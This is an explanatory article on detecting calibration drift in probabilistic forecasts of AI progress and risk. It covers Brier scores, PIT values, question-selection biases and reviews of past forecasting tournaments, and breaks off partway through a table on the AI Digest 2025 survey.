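# Monitoring calibration drift in forecasts of AI capabilities and risks

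## What calibration drift is and why AI forecasts need watching

Calibration drift is a change over time in how well a source's stated probabilities match outcomes. Any source that regularly publishes probabilities can drift, whether it is a weather service, a panel of experts or a statistical model. Many such sources now publish forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI). Research institutes survey experts about what AI systems will be able to do and when, AI companies estimate when their own models will reach dangerous capabilities, and at least one public dashboard shows probabilities of catastrophe that language models generate automatically. Some of these forecasts inform safety plans and regulation, so it matters whether a source that was reliable two years ago still is. Monitoring for drift means comparing forecasts with outcomes as they become known, using statistical methods to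 distinguish real changes from chance.

### Forecasts, horizons and resolution

A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes of a question. The forecaster gives a single probability for a yes/no question, and a whole distribution or a few points on it for a quantity such as a test score. Resolution is the official settling of the question once the outcome is clear, and the horizon is the time between the forecast and resolution.

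The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and expert surveys, included a short-term forecast in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). On 10 September 2026, it asked four leading language models to predict the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite measure of AI ability, for 10 March 2027. Their median answer was 176. The forecast can be checked against the index's top score for that date.

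Other forecasts look decades ahead. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, some reaching to 2100. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to resolve, and the next group resolves in 2030. Nobody can wait for every question to resolve before checking whether the forecasts are sound.

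### Calibration, sharpness and accuracy

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a source is well calibrated, about 30% of the events it gives a 30% chance will happen. The table below follows an imaginary panel that answers 200 yes/no questions a year.

| Stated probability | Questions per year | Events in year 1 | Events in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 5 (10%) | 11 (22%) |
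| 30% | 40 | 12 (30%) | 20 (50%) |
| 50% | 20 | 10 (50%) | 14 (70%) |
| 70% | 40 | 28 (70%) | 34 (85%) |
| 90% | 50 | 45 (90%) | 48 (96%) |

In year 1 the panel is calibrated. In year 2, events in every row happen more often than the panel forecast, and those it gave a 30% chance happen 50% of the time. Real records are less tidy than the year 1 column because of chance, which typically moves the observed frequency by about seven percentage points for 40 questions at 30%.

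Calibration is only part of what makes a forecast good. Another part is sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecasts are. Yes/no forecasts are sharper the closer they are to 0 or 1. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) describes sharpness as a property of the forecasts alone, and calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the events. If the imaginary panel had answered "50%" to every question in year 1, it would still have been calibrated, since 100 of the 200 events happened, but its answers would not have helped distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

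Accuracy, the closeness of forecasts to outcomes, depends on both properties. The usual measure for yes/no questions is the Brier score, which goes back to the US Weather Bureau and Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

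Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible score is 1. (Brier's figures are twice as large because he added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately.) In the 30% row for year 1, each of the 12 events that happened adds (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, and each of the 28 that did not happen adds 0.3² = 0.09, which makes 8.4 for the row. The five rows total 30.8, and dividing by 200 questions gives a score of 0.154. The panel that always answers "50%" scores 0.25.

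Both panels are calibrated, so the whole gap comes from sharpness. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) gives the general result that, among forecasts calibrated in the sense of the table, a forecast has the lowest expected loss exactly when it is the sharpest. ("Resolution" in that title refers to a component of the score, not to settling a question.) Brier had already illustrated the point with ten actual rain forecasts. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a constant forecast of 30% would have been perfectly calibrated over those ten. It would have scored 0.42 on his scale, while the forecaster scored 0.19.

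The year 2 column is more instructive for monitoring because it shows how someone who watched only the average score could easily overlook drift. Its Brier score is 0.170, barely worse than 0.154, although the 30% row is off by 20 points. Most of the score reflects the ordinary unpredictability of events, and a large shift in calibration adds only a little.

### What a few misses can mean

Suppose a panel gives each of ten events a 20% chance, so it expects two to happen, but four do. This could be bad luck. If the outcomes are independent, a perfectly calibrated panel will see four or more events happen in about 12% of such batches.

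It could also be a constant bias. Perhaps events that this panel puts at 20% have always happened 40% of the time. Calibration is then poor but has not drifted, and a reader can correct the forecasts by reading every "20%" as "40%".

Calibration has drifted if events the panel gives a 20% chance used to happen 20% of the time and now happen 40% of the time. The ten latest questions would look the same under a constant bias, so only the earlier record can show which it is. Drift also needs a different correction, because one fitted to the whole history would fall between the old relationship of forecasts to outcomes and the new one, and would be wrong for both periods.

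Harder questions are the most deceptive of the four explanations. When a panel moves from questions on which it can justifiably say 90% to questions on which it can only say 60%, the share of outcomes that go against it rises from one in ten to four in ten and its Brier score worsens from 0.09 to 0.24, but its calibration doesn't change. If the panel keeps saying 90% on the harder questions, its calibration does get worse, but the cause is the new mix of questions, and the panel may be reasoning just as it did before.

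A forecaster can change a forecast without any drift in calibration. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. He revised the date in response to new measurements and newly tested models, as a forecaster should. Judging whether his dates are calibrated requires comparing them with outcomes.

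### False alarms, missed changes and delay

Statisticians put a number on the bad-luck explanation with a p-value: the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the forecasts are in fact calibrated. For four events out of ten at 20%, the p-value is 0.12. The significance level, often 0.05, is the threshold an analyst fixes in advance, raising an alarm only when the p-value falls to it or below. (A p-value of 0.12 does not mean a 12% chance that the panel is calibrated, a common misreading.)

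A monitoring rule can fail by raising an alarm when nothing has changed (a false alarm) or by raising none after a real change (a missed change). The table gives the rates of both errors for a few simple rules, applied to events that the panel gives a 20% chance. We assume that after a change, 40% of these events happen.

| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarm, if nothing has changed | Missed change, if the true rate is now 40% |
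|---|---|---|
| 4 or more of 10 events happen | 12% | 38% |
| 5 or more of 10 | 3% | 63% |
| 6 or more of 10 | 0.6% | 83% |
| 16 or more of 50 | 3% | 10% |

With ten questions, a stricter alarm rule produces fewer false alarms but misses more changes. The rule in the last row has the same false-alarm rate as the five-of-ten rule and misses far fewer changes, but it needs fifty resolved questions instead of ten. If ten questions resolve each quarter, the analyst has to wait fifteen months instead of three. The time between a real change and the alarm is the detection delay. Better detectors can improve the tradeoff, but for a given detector and flow of outcomes, fewer false alarms mean a longer wait or more missed changes.

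The right balance between false alarms and delay in detecting drift depends on how much harm each does. A panel that adjusts good forecasts after a false alarm makes them worse, so it may prefer a strict rule that requires strong evidence of drift. Delay is the greater risk for a company whose safety measures must be ready before its models reach some capability.

### One check or continuous monitoring

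Analysts traditionally test calibration by picking a period, waiting for it to end and running one test on all the forecasts in it. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, show the weakness of this method with the example of a weather forecaster who has updated her prediction model and plans to test its daily forecasts after a year. Halfway through, she happens to notice a strong bias. If she computes an ordinary p-value then, it will be invalid, because it is valid only if she fixed the sample size beforehand, and here the data prompted her to stop and test. If she waits until the end of the year, the bias may reverse in the second half and cancel the earlier error, so the forecasts may pass as calibrated over the whole year.

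Errors can cancel almost completely in this way. Gneiting and colleagues discuss an example, first described by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, in which a chief forecaster hands each task at random to one of three students. One student's forecasts are always too high, another's are always too low, and the third's are too spread out. The pooled forecasts pass the standard check for calibration almost perfectly, although every one of them is faulty.

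Continuous monitoring means checking calibration after every resolution, or every batch of them, and being able to raise an alarm each time. It detects a bias sooner, before a later one can hide it, but it also raises the chance of a false alarm. An analyst who applies the five-of-ten rule to ten successive batches from a perfectly calibrated panel has a 28% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 3% for a single batch. A monitoring system therefore needs tests that account for repeated checks.

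### The kinds of AI forecast that can be monitored

AI forecasts come in several forms, and they differ in how readily an analyst can compare them with outcomes.

- Yes/no questions fit the calibration table directly. One question in the 2022 tournament was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, put the probability at 1%, and experts in the field at 9%.
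- Quantile forecasts of benchmark scores name a value together with the probability that the result will fall below it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on a survey from late 2025 in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The median expert's central forecast for the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Analysts put such forecasts on a common scale by converting each outcome into a PIT value, the probability that the forecast gave to results at or below it.
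- Extrapolated trends come from a formula. The AI Futures Model, which its developers describe in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), originally derived the arrival of the automated coder from "time horizons", measurements by the research organisation METR of how long a coding task AI systems can complete. A bare trend line gives a single value, so the modeller has to attach a range of error before anyone can test its calibration.
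- Arrival dates can stay open for many years, but a forecaster who gives several dates with probabilities allows earlier checks. The LEAP survey asked when three companies with at most five full-time employees each would first report valuations of $10 billion or more. The median expert gave 5% to the end of 2027 and 50% to the end of 2032. Each deadline works as a yes/no question, although the answers depend on one another.
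- Probabilities of harm are the hardest to check, since the events are meant to be rare. The institute's automated dashboard put the probability of a global catastrophe with AI as its immediate cause at 0.01% within twelve months, 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050. By "catastrophe" it means the death of at least a tenth of the world's population.

Someone monitoring calibration can mistake the spread of forecasts in a survey summary for a probability. In the same LEAP survey, the top quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on the programming benchmark by 2030. This describes disagreement between forecasters and does not mean that any one of them gave such a score a 25% chance. Calibration has to be measured using probabilities that the person or panel being assessed actually stated.

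### Who would use a monitor

Forecasting panels are the obvious users of drift monitoring because they question the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the first time LEAP repeated a question, on AI's effect on society by 2040, which shows how opinion changes. The same survey wave also asked about near-term results on METR's time-horizon benchmark, and questions like that provide the outcomes needed to test calibration.

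AI developers have a more practical reason to watch for drift. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, signatories sort serious risks into tiers and describe the protections each tier would require. They also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. These estimates may be time ranges or probability distributions, and may draw on surveys and forecasts made jointly with other companies. METR (2025) includes a section for them in a template that developers can adapt. If a company starts predicting dates that are too late, its models will reach a tier before the protections are in place, so it would want to detect the drift earlier, from forecasts that resolve sooner.

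Regulators see the estimates of several companies at once. The Code is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a developer to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission's AI Office chairs a taskforce of the signatories. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, the taskforce's third meeting considered how to combine the companies' estimates into an industry-wide view. Averaging reduces errors that differ from company to company but not errors that all of them share, so a regulator relying on the combined figure would also need to check it against outcomes.

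## Turning resolved forecasts into data that can be monitored

To test a forecasting record for drift, each resolved question must first be converted into a number. The arithmetic is simple. It is mostly harder to decide which questions to count, which version of a forecast to use and when a question is ready to score. A careless choice can make a perfectly calibrated panel appear to have drifted.

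### Residuals for yes/no questions

For a yes/no question, the analyst subtracts the stated probability p from the outcome y (1 for yes, 0 for no):

residual = y − p

A 30% forecast has a residual of 0.7 if the event happens and −0.3 if it does not. When forecasts are calibrated, the residuals average zero, since 0.3 × 0.7 and 0.7 × (−0.3) cancel. In the imaginary panel's second year, 20 of the 40 events it put at 30% happened, so the residuals for that row average +0.20.

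The Brier score squares the residual and so loses its sign. A positive average residual means that events are happening more often than the panel forecast. Faster AI progress makes a yes more likely on "Will a model pass 80% this year?" but less likely on "Will every model stay below 80% this year?" An analyst who wants to know whether a panel expects progress too soon or too late therefore has to code all the questions in the same direction before averaging the residuals.

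Averaging can also hide overconfidence. Suppose that 20% of a panel's "10%" events happen, and 80% of its "90%" events. The residuals average +0.10 in the first group and −0.10 in the second, so they cancel out if the groups are the same size. If the analyst reverses the sign of the residual for every forecast below 50%, both groups average −0.10, showing that the outcomes the panel thought more likely happened less often than it forecast. Both the original and the sign-reversed residuals are worth keeping.

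Residuals differ in size as well. A 50% forecast always misses by 0.5, while a calibrated 1% forecast nearly always misses by 0.01 and very occasionally by 0.99. Dividing each residual by its standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), puts them on one scale, but a 1% event that happens then counts about ten times as much as either outcome of a 50% forecast.

### PIT values for full distributions

When a forecast gives the whole distribution of a quantity, the analyst records its probability integral transform (PIT) value, which is the probability the forecast gave to results at or below the actual one. If a panel gave 80% to a benchmark score of 62 or less and the score turns out to be 62, the PIT value is 0.80. Over many calibrated forecasts, PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

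Some forecasts put a lump of probability in one place. On Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, a forecaster answers a numerical question with a curve between two bounds and, if the bounds are open, a probability that the answer lies outside them. If someone puts 15% above the upper bound and the result lands there, the PIT value could be anything from 0.85 to 1. Arnold and colleagues handle such cases by drawing a random number within the range, which preserves the even spread of PIT values expected from calibrated forecasts. The analyst should store that number, or the record will change every time someone reruns the calculation.

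A histogram of PIT values separates the common faults. Bias tilts it to one side, intervals that are too narrow give it a U shape, and intervals that are too wide give it a hump in the middle. The table shows the percentage of PIT values in each fifth of the range for some moderately bad forecasts, assuming bell-shaped distributions. (Because of rounding, some rows add up to 101.)

| Forecasts | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
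|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Too low by half a standard deviation | 9 | 14 | 18 | 23 | 37 |
| Half as wide as they should be | 34 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 34 |
| Twice as wide as they should be | 5 | 26 | 39 | 26 | 5 |

If benchmark forecasts produce the tilted pattern, AI systems are scoring higher than the panel expected, and raising the forecasts would help. A U shape means that results surprise the panel in both directions, so the intervals need to be wider, and raising or lowering the forecasts would not help. Each histogram covers a whole period, so drift appears as a change of shape from one period to the next. Analysts can also follow the PIT values one by one by building e-values from them.

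### When forecasters give only quantiles

Suppose a forecaster in an expert survey gives only these values for the top score on a benchmark at the end of 2027:

| Chance that the result is at or below the value | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 22 | 30 | 41 | 55 | 70 |

The result of 61 lies between the 75% and 90% values, so the PIT value is between 0.75 and 0.90. A result of 85 would put it between 0.90 and 1, and nobody could tell whether the forecaster had thought such a score fairly unlikely or almost impossible.

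Arnold and colleagues extend the definition of calibration to cover these ranges. Over many forecasts, the lower ends must tend to be no higher than evenly spread values would be, and the upper ends no lower. This standard is easier to meet when the ranges are wide. With the levels above, they are 25 points wide in the middle, so the forecasts could be somewhat miscalibrated there and still pass. Asking for more quantiles in a survey makes the test stricter.

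A simpler check is to count the results that fall outside the outer quantiles. Of 40 calibrated forecasts with these levels, about 4 results should fall below the 10% value and about 4 above the 90% value. If 9 fall below and 8 above, the intervals are probably too narrow. Each quantile is also a yes/no forecast (here, a 75% chance of a score of 55 or less), so the analyst can compute a residual from it, but five residuals from one question are far from independent. Fitting a smooth curve through the points would give a single PIT value, but the analyst would have to assume the curve's shape beyond the outermost quantiles.

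### Which version of a forecast to score

Forecasters revise their answers while a question is open, and the score depends heavily on which answer the analyst uses. Suppose a panel's forecast on a twelve-month question stands at 30% for the first six months, 60% for the next four and 95% for the last two. If the event happens, the first forecast scores much worse than the last.

| Forecast scored | Residual | Squared error |
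|---|---|---|
| The last one before the question closes | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| The one standing a quarter of the way through | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| All of them, weighted by time | 0.49 | 0.30 |

Scoring forecasts when a question closes mostly measures whether the panel has followed the news. In Metaculus's public track record, for example, the community's Brier score on questions resolved by mid-March 2023 was about 0.09 at resolution but 0.126 when averaged over the time the questions were open.

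In an analysis of its AI questions (64 yes/no and 88 numerical), Metaculus averaged scores over time, from the first forecast to the question's close, weighting each forecast's score by how long the forecast stood. An outside analysis of the platform's AI questions instead used the community forecast a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer became obvious.

An average over time is a reasonable measure of accuracy, but it is awkward for calibration. A question that stood at 10% for half its life and at 90% for the other half averages 50%, a probability that the panel never stated. A single snapshot avoids this. For monitoring, a snapshot at a fixed time before the scheduled deadline, such as six months, is usually better than one at a fixed fraction of the question's life, although it leaves out questions that opened later than that. A quarter of the way through,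 a one-year question has nine months left and a twenty-year question has fifteen years. If snapshots are taken at a fixed fraction and the panel starts to answer longer questions, the horizon of the scored forecasts lengthens too, and any difference in calibration between short and long horizons will look like drift.

### Why early results lean towards yes

A question such as "Will X happen by the end of 2030?" can resolve yes on any day before the deadline, but it can resolve no only when the deadline passes. The first results are therefore nearly all yes, however good the forecasts are.

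In this example, 100 such questions open at the start of 2027, each with a forecast of 40%. We assume that the forecasts are perfectly calibrated and that the risk is the same every year.

| End of | Resolved yes so far | Resolved no so far | Yes as a share of resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 12 | 0 | 100% |
| 2028 | 23 | 0 | 100% |
| 2029 | 32 | 0 | 100% |
| 2030 | 40 | 60 | 40% |

An analyst who scores questions as they resolve sees only residuals of +0.6 for three years and concludes that the panel badly underestimates AI progress. Then 60 residuals of −0.4 arrive almost at once, and the monitor may raise an alarm in the opposite direction. Opening a new batch every year balances the positive and negative residuals only after the oldest batches reach their deadlines. If each batch is larger than the last, some bias remains even then, because recent questions always outnumber old ones.

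Tests of language models as forecasters have the same problem. Researchers often "backtest" a model by asking it about past events as though they hadn't happened yet. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, show that keeping only the resolved questions can give the answers away. Suppose a 2025 test includes a question from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question has already resolved, the answer must be no. In two existing datasets, at least 3.8% and at least 10% of the questions allowed this kind of deduction. They propose keeping only questions for which every possible answer could be checked by the date of the test.

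For a panel, this means selecting questions by their scheduled deadline and scoring none of them before it, even if they resolve yes early. The method needs no assumptions and works well for questions that run for a few months, but a four-year question that resolves yes in its third month would contribute nothing for another 45 months.

Longer questions can enter the record year by year if the analyst converts the forecast into a conditional probability for each year, meaning the chance that the event happens in that year if it has not happened already. A forecast of 40% over four years, at constant risk, becomes

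1 − (1 − 0.40)^(1/4) ≈ 0.12

or about 12% a year. Every question still open at the start of a year then produces one residual at the end of it. In the batch above, 12 events happen among 100 open questions in 2027 and 10 or 11 among the remaining 88 in 2028. The residuals average about zero in both years.

The assumption of constant risk can be badly wrong. In the LEAP survey's question about tiny companies with valuations of $10 billion, the median expert gave a 50% chance by the end of 2032. Constant risk over the seven years from 2026 would imply 18% by the end of 2027, more than three times the panel's own figure of 5%. A monitor using the 18% would soon judge the panel too optimistic, based on a forecast the panel never made. It is better to use the panel's probabilities for the dates it was given. If nothing has happened by the end of 2027, they imply a 45/95, or 47%, chance that it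 will happen in the next five years.

Time-averaged scores contain a less obvious form of the same bias if questions close as soon as the event happens. Suppose an event has a 20% risk in each of two years. A calibrated panel gives it 36% in the first year and, if it hasn't happened, 20% in the second. If the event happens in the first year, the question closes early and its average includes only the 36% forecast. Across many such questions (treating events as happening at the end of the year), the time-averaged residual is +0.06 instead of zero. Dividing each question's summed residual by the scheduled two years, instead of the time the question was open, removes the bias.

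### Annulled, ambiguous and overdue questions

A platform may annul a question because its wording was faulty or its data source has disappeared. Leaving out annulled questions does no harm if the annulments are unrelated to the answers. That assumption is risky for AI benchmarks, because maintainers may retire a benchmark when models have nearly mastered it, and questions about high scores are then annulled just as they are about to resolve yes.

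Suppose a calibrated panel gives 30% to each of 40 such questions, and 12 would resolve yes. If the platform annuls 6 of those 12, the record shows 6 events among 34 questions, or 18%, and the panel appears to overestimate what AI will do. The analyst can test how much this matters by counting the annulled questions first as no, which gives 15%, and then as yes, which gives 30%. If an alarm appears under only one of these assumptions, it depends on how the annulled questions would have resolved, which nobody knows. The analyst should keep the annulled questions on file, with the reason and date for each, because a rising number of them is itself a warning.

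When people dispute an answer, the safest course is to use the official resolution, even if the analyst disagrees with it, and then repeat the test without the disputed questions. Choosing case by case gives the analyst too much influence over the result. Overdue questions need a fixed waiting period because a question may resolve yes within days of a company's announcement, while one that should resolve no can stay open for months until someone closes it. This difference recreates the bias towards yes even among questions with the same deadline.

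### Percentages that are not probabilities

Some percentages in survey reports cannot be used in a calibration test. The first LEAP survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

Bouchard (2025) pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that LEAP had asked panellists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the progress made. A predicted share of the vote is not a probability. If an election model predicts that a candidate will win 55% of the vote, the chance of victory may be 70% or 90%. Similarly, a panellist who is 51% sure that 30% of colleagues will choose "slow" and one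 who is 99% sure of it would both answer 30%.

The answer reveals little because respondents with different forecasts can give the same one. In an invented example, one respondent gives rapid progress a 20% chance and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it comes and 10% if it does not. The expected share is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%. Another respondent gives rapid progress only a 5% chance and also expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it comes, but expects 21% to choose it if it does not. The expected share is again about 24%.

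Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, initially defended presenting the results as probabilities. He argued that using the panel's later judgement to settle the question made it possible to reward accuracy, and he agreed to add the missing words "best matching". By 2 December, the institute had gone further and changed the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The correction makes clear what LEAP asked, but it cannot show how each respondent understood the question.

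The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030. If 60% do, that expert will have missed by 37 percentage points. It would be a mistake for a monitor to treat rapid progress as an event that happened and record a residual of 1 − 0.23 = 0.77. The respondents gave no range around their predicted shares, so the 2030 vote can test their accuracy but not their calibration.

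In its survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP panellists would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert answered 80%. This question also relies on the panel's judgement, but it has a yes/no outcome. The institute then asked for dates, assuming the event occurs. The median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

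Those conditional figures have to be converted to unconditional probabilities before anyone can score them. For a forecaster who gave these answers, the unconditional probabilities are 0.8 × 25% = 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Scoring the 2050 forecast as 50% would overstate the forecaster's probability by ten percentage points. The analyst should multiply each respondent's answers before taking a median, because the product of two medians is not generally the median of the products.

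### Rules to fix before any outcome is seen

All these choices let even an honest analyst settle on the version with the more striking result. Writing down four rules before seeing any outcome guards against this.

The inclusion rule defines which questions enter the record. It might admit every question from a named survey that has a deadline in the monitoring period and a panel forecast recorded before the answer became known. It should also cover annulments and late resolutions. Forecasts by language models need an extra condition, because the models may have learned the answer in training. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) treats a question as clean only if it resolves after the model's training cutoff. A model's release date is a safer limit, because developers' stated cutoffs are not fully reliable. Paleka and colleagues got a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October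 2023 to give the date of a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents in mid-November 2023, although they allow that it may have guessed.

The snapshot rule specifies which forecast to score. It should measure time from the scheduled deadline because the actual closing date can depend on the answer.

The category rule assigns each question to a stream from its text alone, on the day the panel answers it. Otherwise someone could later hide the drift by moving the worst misses into a separate stream. Questions in different formats should also go into separate streams, because a panel that switched formats halfway through would appear to have changed its mind. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey in which the median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds with examples of rare events beside the question.

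The order rule matters because a running test processes results one at a time, and many questions share a deadline of 31 December. Suppose ten events with 20% forecasts resolve on that day and two of them happen. The residuals add up to zero, but the running total reaches 1.6 if the two that happened are entered first and −1.6 if they are entered last. A detector that tracks the total could therefore raise an alarm in one order but not the other. To avoid this, the analyst can process each day's results as a single batch or sort them by a question number assigned in advance. The analyst enters late resolutions and corrections on the day they arrive, so that anyone can reproduce a past alarm from what the analyst knew at the time.

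## How AI forecasts have compared with outcomes so far

Since 2023, several groups have compared old AI forecasts with what happened. The forecasters include tournament entrants competing for prizes and readers of a newsletter, and they predicted quantities such as benchmark scores and company revenue.

### The Metaculus AI Progress tournament

In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus to run a forecasting tournament on AI progress. It had prize money and 111 questions about outcomes between six months and more than six years ahead. The questions covered records on AI benchmarks, computing power, numbers of new research papers, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. By June 2023, 69 of them had resolved unambiguously. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored Metaculus's combined forecast on each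 of these 69 at the time the question closed.

He computed a PIT value for every question and reversed it where a lower number meant faster progress, so that a high value always meant AI had moved faster than forecast. The pooled values passed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test for an even spread between 0 and 1, but the results differed by category. Benchmark scores had risen faster than the forecasters expected, while computing power and paper counts had grown more slowly. Economic indicators were slightly below forecast, but chance could explain the difference.

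Opposite biases cancel in a pool because the PIT values from one group of forecasts are most common where those from the other are least common. Suppose half the forecasts are too low by half a standard deviation and the other half are too high by the same amount. The table shows the percentage of PIT values in each fifth of the range, again assuming bell-shaped distributions.

| Forecasts | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
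|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low by half a standard deviation | 9 | 14 | 18 | 23 | 37 |
| Too high by half a standard deviation | 37 | 23 | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Both, in equal numbers | 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 23 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the cumulative share of PIT values and the share expected if they were evenly spread. The true gap is about 20 percentage points in each half alone but only 3 in the pool. With 69 questions, the test rejects calibration at the 0.05 level only if the gap is at least about 16 points. The average PIT value doesn't reveal the miscalibration either, because the halves' averages of 0.64 and 0.36 combine to 0.50. If the mix of questions shifted from computing power to benchmarks, that average would rise and look like drift.

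The difference between benchmarks and the other categories was statistically significant, with some doubt about economics, but Prieto was cautious about what it meant for AI. Some of the computing questions concerned the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations and have little to do with training AI. The number of papers over six months may depend more on conference dates than on growth in the field. Most of the questions also resolved before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

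Results also fell far below the forecasts too often. When a result was below a forecast's median, it was more likely to be below the 10% value than between the 10% and 50% values. With calibrated forecasts, only a fifth of the results below the median would be below the 10% value. Even so, about 70% of the forecasts did better than a flat distribution over the question's range, and Prieto found no sign that forecasts were less accurate when questions took longer to resolve after closing. He also looked at an earlier Metaculus series, from late 2019 and early 2020, in which top forecasters and AI safety experts took part. He found no bias in it, but its 34 resolved questions were too few to look for opposite biases in different categories.

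### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 169 participants in this tournament made their forecasts between June and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT was released. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, four AI results stood out as better than the participants had expected. Three were scores on language-model benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was AI systems' gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

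| Result | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Low probabilities like these do not by themselves show miscalibration. A forecaster who divides the possible scores on a benchmark into many bins has to give most of them a small probability, and one of them will contain the result. Suppose a calibrated forecaster uses seven bins and gives them 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 5%. Over many such forecasts, the bin that contains the result will have had an average probability of

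0.30² + 2(0.20²) + 2(0.10²) + 2(0.05²) = 0.195

or about 20%, much like the superforecasters' figure for QuALITY. Dates raise the same difficulty. Someone who spreads an event evenly over thirty years gives each year about 3%, so a fair test of a date forecast uses the probability that the event happens by a certain year, with all earlier years included.

The direction of the errors is better evidence of bias. A forecaster with the seven bins above gives 10% to a very high score and 10% to a very low one, and only the PIT value shows which occurred. In the tournament, AI did better than expected all four times. If the results were independent, that would happen by chance one time in sixteen, but they are not independent because all four reflect progress in the same few language models.

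There is other evidence of the same bias for MATH. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt that tracked benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress, and actual performance fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions", which means the PIT values were close to 1.

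The tournament's participants overestimated progress in some technologies outside AI. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. An average over all 38 questions would therefore mix errors in both directions, as the Metaculus pool did.

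The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither. Taking the median of their forecasts raised accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. The no-change rule would have missed the whole rise in MATH scores, but it did well overall because few of the 38 questions involved such fast progress. Readers who care mainly about AI would learn more from the same comparison on the AI questions alone.

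### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast how AI would progress during 2025. It recruited them mainly through X and its own newsletter, and 421 responded. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, 73% of respondents said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Their views were far from typical of the public. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

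The forecast in the table is the median of the respondents' medians. Some respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and the last column shows how often the result fell within it.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
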